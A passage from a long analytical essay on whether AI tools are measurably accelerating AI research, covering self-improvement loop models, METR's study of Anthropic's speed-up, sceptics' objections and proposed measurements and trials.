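Naam thinks the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. If the threshold is 15% per ECI point, each point now adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Over 16 points, agents would have raised total effort to between 1.3 and 1.6 times its original level. That is far below 4x, but it lies between the previous section's two rough estimates of research acceleration, 1.23 and 1.77. So Naam could accept most of what Anthropic's staff say about their own speed and still reach his conclusion,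 provided that most of each researcher's gain does not carry over to the laboratory as a whole. He adds that he could be wrong and that the data need to improve.

According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate a model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes explosive progress less likely.

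That conclusion doesn't settle whether progress can feed on itself, because Jones's formula already assumes that ideas get harder to find, and acceleration can still sustain itself if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty. The answer depends on how much harder ideas are getting. If the return to research were one half, each ECI point would have to add about 31% to research effort, and even the hypothetical laboratory that gained 20% per point would fall short. The rising cost of progress is ambiguous evidence, since costs also rise when progress is steady.

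### Computing power, data and judgement

The calibration combines people, agents and chips into a single quantity, research effort, so it does not show whether more of one can make up for a shortage of another. If agents can design smaller or better experiments, a laboratory can keep speeding up with the chips it has. If every new idea needs a fixed amount of testing, agents will help only until the chips are fully occupied. Adding more agents after that would achieve nothing, and the gain per ECI point would fall to zero, however high it had been.

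Experiments took up about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took up the other 10%, according to an Epoch estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a laboratory limited by chips could still progress quickly, but no faster than the chip supply allowed. Two economists tried to measure how well researchers and chips substitute for each other in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

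Better algorithms may also help only in larger training runs. Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress has been much faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case, new algorithms would do nothing without larger runs, and models would stop improving soon after their training compute stopped growing. But laboratories may have found methods that suit large models because they were planning to build them. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that need fewer of them.

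Data could be another limit. Much of what counts as algorithmic progress may be progress in choosing and making training data. Laboratories seem able to gain from filtering internet text only once, but agents could help them produce far more practice tasks for the later stages of training.

People still judge what is worth trying. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

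METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR is not confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, according to Infobae. Zvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks.

Money can relieve some of these shortages. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data to improve the models further. Cunningham and colleagues leave this second loop out of their calibration, partly because it works more slowly. It could keep progress accelerating even if the research loop alone were too weak to do so.

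### Low-hanging apples

Jones's formula treats all research effort as alike, but agents may be good at finding some improvements and unable to find others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while an agent picks the low ones quickly and cannot reach the rest.

Suppose 100 apples are left and an agent can reach 40 of them. It picks those 40 within days, and running it again yields nothing more. If people keep picking a tenth of the remaining apples each month, as they did before the agent was used, the remaining 60 become 54 after one month and about 49 after two. Much like the one-off doubling above, the agent has moved the laboratory forward without making it permanently faster.

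Evidence from early 2026 is consistent with this. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, competitors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Four of the recent records involved AI systems. Two of the AI contributions saved about 1% each, while Muon, a training method that people invented during the contest, saved 21%. In another test, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to his own training code over two days. About 20 worked, and together they made training 11% more efficient. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

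Each new generation of agents can find improvements that the previous one could not, so progress jumps after a release. Laboratories release models so often that these jumps may blend into a smooth trend. A measurement taken soon after a release could overstate the lasting gain, while one taken after the agents have exhausted the improvements they can find could make them look useless.

In this model, acceleration sustains itself if there are enough improvements just beyond what the agents can currently find. Measured by time horizon, each doubling of the agents' horizon has to yield improvements that more than double the horizon of the next generation. Small gains today show that there were few easy improvements, or that people had already found them. They are weak evidence about how many harder improvements remain, unless the supply is similar at every level of difficulty.

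### The last tasks

Amdahl's law is another reason gains could stay small for a long time. If AI does a share s of research instantly, researchers' output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which is 2x at 50%, 50x at 98% and 100x at 99%. Going from 98% to 99% therefore doubles output, just as automating the first half did.

Noahpinion quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who expects the last stage before full automation of AI research to go quickly. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, where people can check the answers and models went from poor to better than the best humans within a few years. Today's AIs work at about ten times human speed, he writes. An automated researcher would also work nights and weekends, so it would do about 50 times as much in a week as a person. If he is right, weak gains shortly before full automation would not reliably predict the gains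 that follow.

The opposing reply is that AI would have to automate research partly before automating it fully, and that the partial stage would be visible. A laboratory whose agents did 80% of the work would have an uplift of 5x even under Amdahl's strict assumptions, and more if its researchers moved towards projects that agents could do. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) made the related objection that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

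The amount of warning would depend on how much research each improvement in the models automates. Suppose, leaving computing power aside, that each ECI point automates one more percentage point of research. Under Amdahl's law, a laboratory would then cross the 15% threshold when AI did about 94% of the work, with an uplift of around 15x. If each point automated five percentage points, the laboratory would cross it at about 68%, with an uplift of only about 3x. Outsiders could easily miss a threefold uplift because much of the gain never shows up in public figures.

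### The time each cycle takes

In many models of this loop, ability can grow without limit by a fixed date. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this result depends on the generation time, which the models usually leave out. The generation time is the time between one AI system and the better system it helps to build.

Suppose each generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After two years efficiency has risen 1,024-fold and growth keeps accelerating, but efficiency is finite on every date. Now suppose each generation only doubles efficiency but takes half as long as the one before. Six months, three months, one and a half months and so on add up to a year, so in this model efficiency doubles infinitely many times within that year. Ord concludes that this second kind of growth requires the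 generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

Nobody expects that to happen literally, because designing, training and testing a model always take some time. Ord thinks faster-than-exponential progress will most likely end when laboratories can no longer shorten that cycle. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said self-improvement probably would not cause an intelligence explosion. But progress can be extremely fast without meeting his stricter definition, as the 1,024-fold example shows.

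Generation time also limits what anyone could have observed so far. If each loop takes six months, there have been three since the release of Claude Code. The loop may be getting shorter at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026. But laboratories can develop several models in parallel, so the time between models doesn't show how long each one took to develop.

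### What weak gains today imply for full automation

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a gain of 9% per ECI point means that acceleration was not sustaining itself on average up to mid-2026. This figure would imply the same for later systems only if the gain per point stopped rising, but under both the apple-picking model and Amdahl's law, it could rise sharply later.

Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, the calculation no longer depends on today's uplift. Ord explains a common model of this stage, in which the number of AI researchers equals computing power times algorithmic efficiency, so doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce even if a laboratory buys no more chips. If labour were the only input, acceleration would sustain itself whenever the return to research was above 1. Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate is almost exactly 1, and the range in the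 table runs from 0.83 to 2.1. Forethought's argument that feedback could overcome diminishing returns is therefore plausible, but the data don't establish it.

Scarce chips would make the condition much harder to meet. If doubling labour raises research effort by a factor of only 2^0.41, as the rough estimate from OpenAI's survey implied, the return to research would have to be above 2.4, higher than every estimate in the table. This model may overstate the difficulty, because AI researchers in it become cheaper but not cleverer, and cleverer researchers might need fewer experiments.

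Small gains today are therefore a much worse sign for full automation if the cause is a shortage of chips than if agents cannot yet do certain tasks.

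## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

If AI greatly speeds up AI research, models should be improving faster than they used to. The best models have improved nearly twice as fast since 2024 as before, and Anthropic's models seem to have started improving twice as fast in late 2025. It is much harder to say how much of either speedup AI caused.

### The measured pace

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 15 points a year after April 2024. That is about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The faster rate has held. A later estimate was 14 points a year from September 2024 on, and the gain from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 works out to about 16.

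Growth in METR's time horizons has sped up too. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon doubled about every six and a half months over the whole period since 2019, but every three months from 2024 on. Later estimates of the recent doubling time, made after METR corrected some of those figures, are closer to four months.

The two measures agree well. By Epoch's rule of thumb, the time horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points, so 8 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 7.5 months, and 15 points a year to a doubling every 4 months. This is not independent confirmation, because the rule comes from comparing the two measures.

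Both measures also depend on tasks whose answers are easy to check. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that noted the speed-up in both, warns that METR tests only coding tasks, on which the laboratories concentrate. It argues that at least one of three things must be true: models can max out these benchmarks without matching people at everything else, the fast pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, or AI with general human-level ability will arrive before 2030.

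The ECI shows no slowdown so far. The time horizon can no longer settle the question, because METR's measurements are unreliable beyond 16 hours and the best models reached that level in the spring of 2026. METR's capability update from late November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

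Todd prefers revenue as a measure because it is hard to game when customers have to pay. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. The growth rate may have risen because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total than when OpenAI, growing three- to fourfold, dominated it. For example, if one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up.

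### Why the cause is hard to establish

Coding agents cannot have caused the 2024 change, because they were still too weak to help much. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a more likely cause. Companies train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024.

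Since then the laboratories have bought more chips, hired more people and extended reasoning training to new kinds of task, all while their agents were improving. Isolating the effect of the agents would require two laboratories with the same chips, staff, data and ideas. One would use AI tools for a year or more, while the other worked without them and did not copy the first one's discoveries. No company is likely to give up its agents for that long. METR had trouble finding developers who would give them up for even half their tasks.

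Researchers therefore compare a laboratory with its own past, and have to guess how fast it would have moved without AI:

change in pace = effect of AI × effect of everything else.

Suppose a laboratory's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before. If hiring and reasoning training alone would have raised the pace by half, then AI multiplied the pace by 1.9/1.5, or about 1.27. If ideas have become harder to find, and the pace without AI would have fallen to 80% of its old level, then AI multiplied the pace by 1.9/0.8, or about 2.4. The same measurement could therefore reflect a modest effect from AI or one larger than the observed speed-up.

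### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the most serious attempt so far to answer this question with inside information. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's records on training, computing power, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code and spending on agents. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic declined a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

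The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called AECI. It includes unreleased models, which the analysis can date by when most employees gained access. METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

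The interval understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. It also leaves out uncertainty about the scale. An index like this estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. If three models, a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130, the rate of progress doubled in the second year. A different assumption about how hard the hardest tasks are might put the third model at 121, in which case the rate hardly changed. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and both may fit the test results. When METR varied its assumption about the spread of task difficulty, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

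METR therefore based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the staff who worked on the study concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They are less sure what the speed-up means for broader and vaguer tasks.

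METR says the estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. METR also says it could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

METR had not expected a large acceleration, since research gets harder and much of the progress depends on larger training runs. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR had also judged in May that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. That record makes it less likely that METR simply accepted the company's account.

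However, Anthropic invited METR because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat. A company that expected no acceleration would have had less reason to request such a study, so the result may not hold for other labs.

### Where the 80% comes from

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs were already growing before October 2025, and growth at the same rate would have kept progress steady. Several other possible causes remain, including hiring, new methods and more computing power for experiments.

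METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the speed-up in late 2025. It estimates that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. This estimate is subjective, and outsiders can't check the reasoning behind it. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the continued fast pace to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the full report.

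Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff also had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

We can estimate how much AI would have to help researchers for the 80% figure to be right. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it alone raised the pace of progress to 1.72. Suppose that better algorithms and larger training runs each used to supply half of all progress. Training runs still supply 0.5, so algorithms must now supply 1.22, which is 2.44 times as much as before. If research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour must have grown by a factor of 2.44 squared, or about six.

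Cotra makes a similar calculation for a full doubling of progress. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. That would require 4 to 9 times the research labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help would have to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She therefore puts the uplift needed by now at perhaps 10x, with wide uncertainty.

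The 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in Slack polls fits surprisingly well, though it is weak evidence. If the staff overestimated by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true figure would be 8x, still enough for the 80%.

Sceptics can also use this calculation to argue against METR. If the agents give researchers an uplift of only 3x, then on the same assumptions algorithms would improve 1.73 times as fast as before, and overall progress would be 1.37 times as fast. AI would then explain only about 40% of the speed-up at Anthropic.

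Hiring is unlikely to explain such a large remainder. The leading labs were already roughly tripling their staff each year, so hiring could have raised the pace of progress only if hiring itself had sped up. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up as much by hiring any number of people, because a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work as one person.

### Did reasoning training just reach Anthropic later?

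A better candidate is the same change in method that probably sped up OpenAI. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, after METR published its report. The best ECI score started to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, but splitting the data by company shows that this increase came from OpenAI's models. Scores for Anthropic's models did not start rising faster until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. That change is visible in ordinary ECI scores without the unreleased models.

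Each company seems to have sped up once, at a different time. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough to cause it. If large-scale reasoning training explains OpenAI's speedup, nostalgebraist asks why it should not explain Anthropic's too.

OpenAI's later record supports this view. Its researchers also rely heavily on agents, yet by its own index, its models have lately improved at close to the pace the best models have kept since 2024. If agents doubled the pace of research wherever people used them, OpenAI should have sped up a second time. Either its agents help less than Anthropic's, or something else has slowed its progress, or agents were not the main cause of Anthropic's speedup.

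METR accepts that other causes mattered in late 2025, so its account is partly compatible with a late arrival of reasoning training. It credits AI mainly with keeping the pace high since then. That makes sense if the gains from a new training method fade as researchers use up the easy improvements, and something else has to replace them. But the best models kept improving at the faster pace for more than a year after OpenAI's change, even though agents were much weaker at first, so it isn't obvious that Anthropic's gains would have faded within a year.

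The apparent speed-up could also be a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models, and a bigger model can raise scores once without changing the rate of progress. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could argue this, but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. The unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up from the 1.7 in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9.

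dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a mixture also fits quite well. In that version, scores jump with Mythos and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. The unreleased models may also add less evidence than they seem to. Two of them share dates with released models, and dprkay takes them to be other versions of the same underlying systems. The scores in each pair differ by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

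A jump followed by a rate of 1.63 would still be a large acceleration, but it would leave less of a speedup to attribute to AI, and it would be below a limit that Anthropic has set for itself.

### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company's models need stronger safeguards. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

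Anthropic's position has moved towards the threshold during the second half of 2026, as these reported statements show.

| Document | Estimate or wording |
|---|---|
| Risk report, August, public version | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Risk report, August, private version | Central estimate just below 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 safety report, September | At least 1.5x |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 safety report, before METR's study came out | 1.7x |
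| Stock-market filing, early November | "may imminently meet" the threshold |

The wording changed more than the estimates did. Brinsa reports that the private August version said its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

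METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Based on her reading of METR's study and the policy, Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

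The answer could be different under the policy's baseline, since the policy requires double the fastest rate of progress that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. METR suspects that the company's progress in 2023–2025 was unusually slow. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate earlier, its present pace might not be double that rate. The condition about the cause is easier to meet, because AI only has to be a plausible explanation. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of whether it meets these conditions.

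### Sceptics and forecasters

Naam accepts that AI's abilities have improved a great deal but does not see them improving any faster. The steady ECI trend since 2024 is consistent with that view. So is Garicano and Imas's finding that progress is becoming more expensive, because a laboratory that spends more to keep a steady pace is not accelerating.

In November Naam added evidence from real work. From June to October 2026, the length of research task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's time horizons implied. *AI 2027* is a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project in which automated research soon leads to superintelligence. Naam concludes that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening.

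Naam's evidence contradicts METR less directly than it seems to. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, the only company METR studied. He also measures what agents can finish without help, while METR heard that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. His evidence is therefore a better objection to forecasts of full automation than to the claim that progress has doubled at Anthropic.

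Zvi writes that METR's report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, and that it puts progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. He changed his own views only slightly because he had already expected something similar. Cotra calls the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Zvi also quotes Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures on who does its research. Todd projects that Claude will lead most of the work by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

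These forecasts depend on the pace continuing to rise, and the public data do not show that it has kept rising since the change in late 2025. Anthropic's scores have followed a roughly straight line since then, according to nostalgebraist. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further, but one year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to tell a straight line from the start of a curve. Another problem with Todd's extrapolation is that it uses figures for who does the work rather than how fast the work goes.

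### Is it still true that no surge is visible?

The third premise of the sceptical argument is that the figures show no surge. This is false if the figures include the pace of AI progress, which nearly doubled for the best models in 2024 and probably nearly doubled at Anthropic in late 2025.

Sceptics can still defend the narrower premise that no public data show a surge caused by AI tools. The speed-up of 2024 came too early for coding agents to have caused it. The timing of Anthropic's speed-up fits, but reasoning training is a serious alternative explanation, and the evidence that might rule it out is confidential. Readers who trust METR's judgement have good reason to think that AI is now speeding up research at Anthropic by a large factor, but published data alone justify much less confidence.

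The steady rise of the best ECI score since 2024 is weak evidence against a recent speed-up at Anthropic. The series includes only the highest score at each date and leaves out unreleased models. While OpenAI was ahead, Anthropic could have doubled its pace and caught up without changing the trend.

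## Which measurements could tell a delay from a real absence?

The lack of a visible surge in productivity has four possible explanations. AI tools may bring no real gain. The gain may be delayed because people and organisations adapt slowly. Bottlenecks, such as code review or scarce chips, may always keep the gain small. Or research may already be much faster without this showing up in the usual measures.

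The table shows what each explanation predicts, compared with a world without AI. Years are counted from the arrival of a useful tool. The entries are inferences from the arguments so far, not published forecasts.

| Measure | Years | No real gain | Delayed gain | Blunted gain | Hidden gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task speed | 1 | Unchanged | Somewhat faster | Much faster | Much faster, but flawed trials miss it |
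| | 3 | Unchanged | Much faster | Much faster | Much faster, if trials improve |
| | 10 | Unchanged | Much faster | Much faster | Much faster |
| Team output | 1 | Unchanged | Hardly changed | Slightly higher | Much higher, but only good records show it |
| | 3 | Unchanged | Clearly higher | Slightly higher | Much higher, but only good records show it |
| | 10 | Unchanged | Much higher | Slightly higher | Much higher |
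| Pace of AI progress | 1 | Unchanged | Hardly changed | Slightly faster | Faster, but only inside laboratories |
| | 3 | Unchanged | Faster | Slightly faster | Faster in public scores too |
| | 10 | Unchanged | Much faster | Close to the old pace | Much faster |
| National productivity | 1 | Unchanged | No visible change | No visible change | No visible change |
| | 3 | Unchanged | Too small to detect | No visible change | Too small to detect |
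| | 10 | Unchanged | Clearly higher | Too small to detect | Clearly higher |

Measuring task speed is the quickest way to test for any gain, but it can't distinguish a delay from a bottleneck, since a developer may be much faster in either case. Measuring team output can, but only over several years, because only a delayed gain would grow over that time. National productivity is nearly useless for the first three years because the figures would be indistinguishable under all four explanations. Finding a hidden gain requires comparing a poor measure with a better one over the same period.

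New agents arrive every few months, so a gain that grows between the first and third years may reflect better agents rather than the end of a delay. A clean test has to keep the tool the same. The first Copilot users provide something close to such a test because their model did not change. Their gain in commits did not grow with time, which is evidence against a long learning period for autocomplete, though agents require people to change much more about how they work.

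More than one explanation may be right. AI could be speeding up research at Anthropic in ways outsiders can't see, while code review limits the gains at a software company and an ordinary manufacturer has barely started using AI.

### Records that laboratories could keep

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how much of AI research is done by AI and what effects this has. Four of them bear most directly on the lack of visible productivity gains.

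One measurement is how researchers spend their time, which software can record by sorting their on-screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI's work. Suppose coding falls from 16 hours of a researcher's week to four, while checking rises from two hours to 14. All 12 hours saved on coding have gone to checking, as we would expect if checking were a bottleneck. If checking then takes less time over the next year with the same tool, the problem was at least partly a delay. The software would miss ideas that come to people on a walk, and many researchers would dislike being monitored.

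A company could also report how it divides its computing power among training, experiments, agents for its own staff, and customers. If the share used by its own agents grows relative to the share used by customers, the company is probably automating more, not just getting bigger. But models that need less computing power could shrink the agents' share even as agents do more. Chan and colleagues rate this information as highly sensitive because it could reveal to competitors how much computing power a company has and how well the company uses it.

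The capital share of research spending is easier to calculate:

capital share = computing costs of research / total research spending × 100.

A laboratory that spends $400 million on researchers and $600 million on computing has a capital share of 60%. That share rises if the laboratory replaces some researchers with agents, but it also rises, to 80%, if the laboratory spends another $1 billion on a larger training run and automates nothing. The capital share is therefore much more useful alongside the breakdown of computing power.

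The fourth proposal is a trial that compares people working alone, agents working alone, and people working with agents under fixed rules. The difference between people with agents and people alone shows how much agents help, and the difference between people with agents and agents alone shows how much people still contribute. The results depend on how skilled the people are and which tasks they get, so trials from different years are hard to compare.

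The first three of these measures track automation rather than progress, and Chan and colleagues warn that one can change much more than the other. If a single step that only people could do were holding research back, and AI then took over that step, progress could jump even though the automation figures hardly moved.

### What economists want laboratories to publish

Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that would help connect automation to the pace of progress. They most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is split among staff, data, experiments and agents, and how many technical advances come from AI.

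Outsiders can't estimate recent algorithmic efficiency well, because they know little about how much computing power companies have used to train models since 2024. With that information, they could check whether models are improving because of better methods or only because of larger training runs. Estimates for small and large models would also show whether new methods work at every scale.

The spending shares matter because they determine how much each input adds to total research effort. Suppose staff and computing power for experiments both triple in a year, while computing power for agents grows 30-fold. If agents account for 5% of spending, research effort grows by a factor of

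3^0.95 × 30^0.05 ≈ 3.4.

If agents account for 20%, the factor is about 4.8. If algorithmic efficiency triples in either case, the return to research would be about 0.9 with the 5% share and 0.7 with the 20% share. For acceleration to sustain itself, each ECI point would then have to add about 17% to research effort with the 5% share, or 22% with the 20% share, rather than the 15% in the earlier calculation.

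The agents' share of research spending also gives a second way to estimate how much an ECI point adds to total research effort. Older estimates imply that one more point improves agents about as much as running 15% to 30% more of them. The gain in total effort is roughly that figure multiplied by the agents' share of spending. With a share of 10%, each point would add 1.5% to 3%. Even using the 30% figure, agents would have to account for half of all research spending for each point to add 15%.

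This calculation assumes that laboratories divide their money well between people, chips and agents. If a laboratory were slow to realise how useful its agents were, it would spend too little on them, and the calculation would understate their effect. It would still be a valuable check on staff surveys, and any laboratory's finance department could supply the missing number, which is the share of the research budget spent on agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that share. OpenAI's November figures for agent use, valued at the prices customers pay, are a start, but they don't include its total research budget.

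### Trials when nobody wants to give up AI

METR's second trial lost part of its comparison group because many developers refused to do half their work without AI. Several methods can avoid this problem, but each has a tradeoff.

METR has considered assigning AI to whole developers instead of single tasks, so that each person uses it for everything or not at all. Developers could no longer keep their most AI-friendly tasks out of the trial, and researchers could measure a full week's output from people who run several agents at once. But more people would refuse to take part, since they might have to give up AI completely. The trial would also have less statistical power. Suppose 56 developers split into two equal groups, and their average times vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. For 80% power, the effect would have to be about

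2.8 × 0.5 × √(2/28) ≈ 0.37,

which means a time saving of about 31%. Measuring each developer's speed before the trial would help, because much of the variation comes from lasting differences between people.

A trial could also give everyone the same fixed tasks. Nobody could then withhold a task, and judges could compare the quality of finished work. This would address a problem in METR's second trial, where some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. But the trial would be less realistic, because developers would be working on someone else's problem, possibly one that resembles the model's training data. It would also miss any benefit from switching to projects that AI makes feasible.

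More people might agree to work without AI if the trial were short and paid well. Fifty developers working for one 40-hour week at $150 an hour would cost $300,000. But a week is too short to learn new habits or reorganise a team, so the trial could detect only an immediate gain. Developers might save the tasks best suited to AI for the following week, which would hide some of the gain. Those used to working with agents might be unusually slow without them, which would exaggerate the gain.

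A trial could give everyone a current model and a random half of them a newer one, so nobody would have to give up AI. This is close to what Cunningham and colleagues request, a randomised trial of the productivity benefit from extra capabilities. If the new model scored three ECI points higher, it would have to raise research effort by a factor of about 1.6 for acceleration to be self-sustaining, so even a rough result could be informative. A laboratory could repeat the trial with every new model by randomly choosing which teams get it first.

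Such a trial measures only the latest improvement. If ten successive models each added 5%, the total gain would be 63%, but each trial would need a large sample to detect a 5% difference. Teams also share discoveries, so the group with the older model would benefit from what the other group learned. If laboratories give everyone the new model within weeks, there is little time for better research results to appear.

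None of these trials shows directly whether chips are the bottleneck. To test that, a laboratory would have to randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team receives. If extra agents helped only the teams that also received extra chips, the gain would be reduced rather than delayed. Ho and Whitfill propose a simpler version that varies only researchers' computing budgets. They explain that existing data can't settle the matter because the answer depends on how large experiments need to be. In one earlier analysis, labour and computing power could replace each other if small experiments were enough, but were strong complements if experiments had to be close in size to the largest training runs.

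This is the most expensive design, and good research ideas arrive so irregularly that a few teams might not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the supply of agents instead of human researchers. An even cheaper option is to ask a laboratory's managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Those answers would share the weaknesses of other staff surveys. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

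### What the same money buys from people and agents

Researchers can let agents work without people instead of asking people to work without AI. METR (2026) proposes measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets, but the person does better on larger ones because agents soon stall, as in the apple-picking model.

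METR estimated how many hours of work it took to gain each percentage point of speed-up in NanoGPT, the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two leading contributors said that six of their records had taken about 140 hours and produced a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per percentage point. A language model's estimates for all the records, corrected to match what the contributors said, gave about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per percentage point, which METR rounded to $2,500.

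METR then gave six agents up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. At METR's rate, people would have made training about 4% faster for $10,000. The contest's maintainer would also have rejected some of the agents' changes as too brittle, leaving about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's.

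The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents, because their costs include computing power for experiments and the human costs don't. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But METR expects cheaper experiments would not have raised the agents' final gain much. The two contributors also spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing across all their records.

Estimating the cost of human work is a bigger problem. METR estimates that contributors spent a total of about 1,650 hours on the contest, but one of them separately reported around 500 hours of thinking and talking about ideas over a year. Counting such time would raise the estimated cost of human work and make agents look better by comparison. The resulting horizons vary enormously.

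| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

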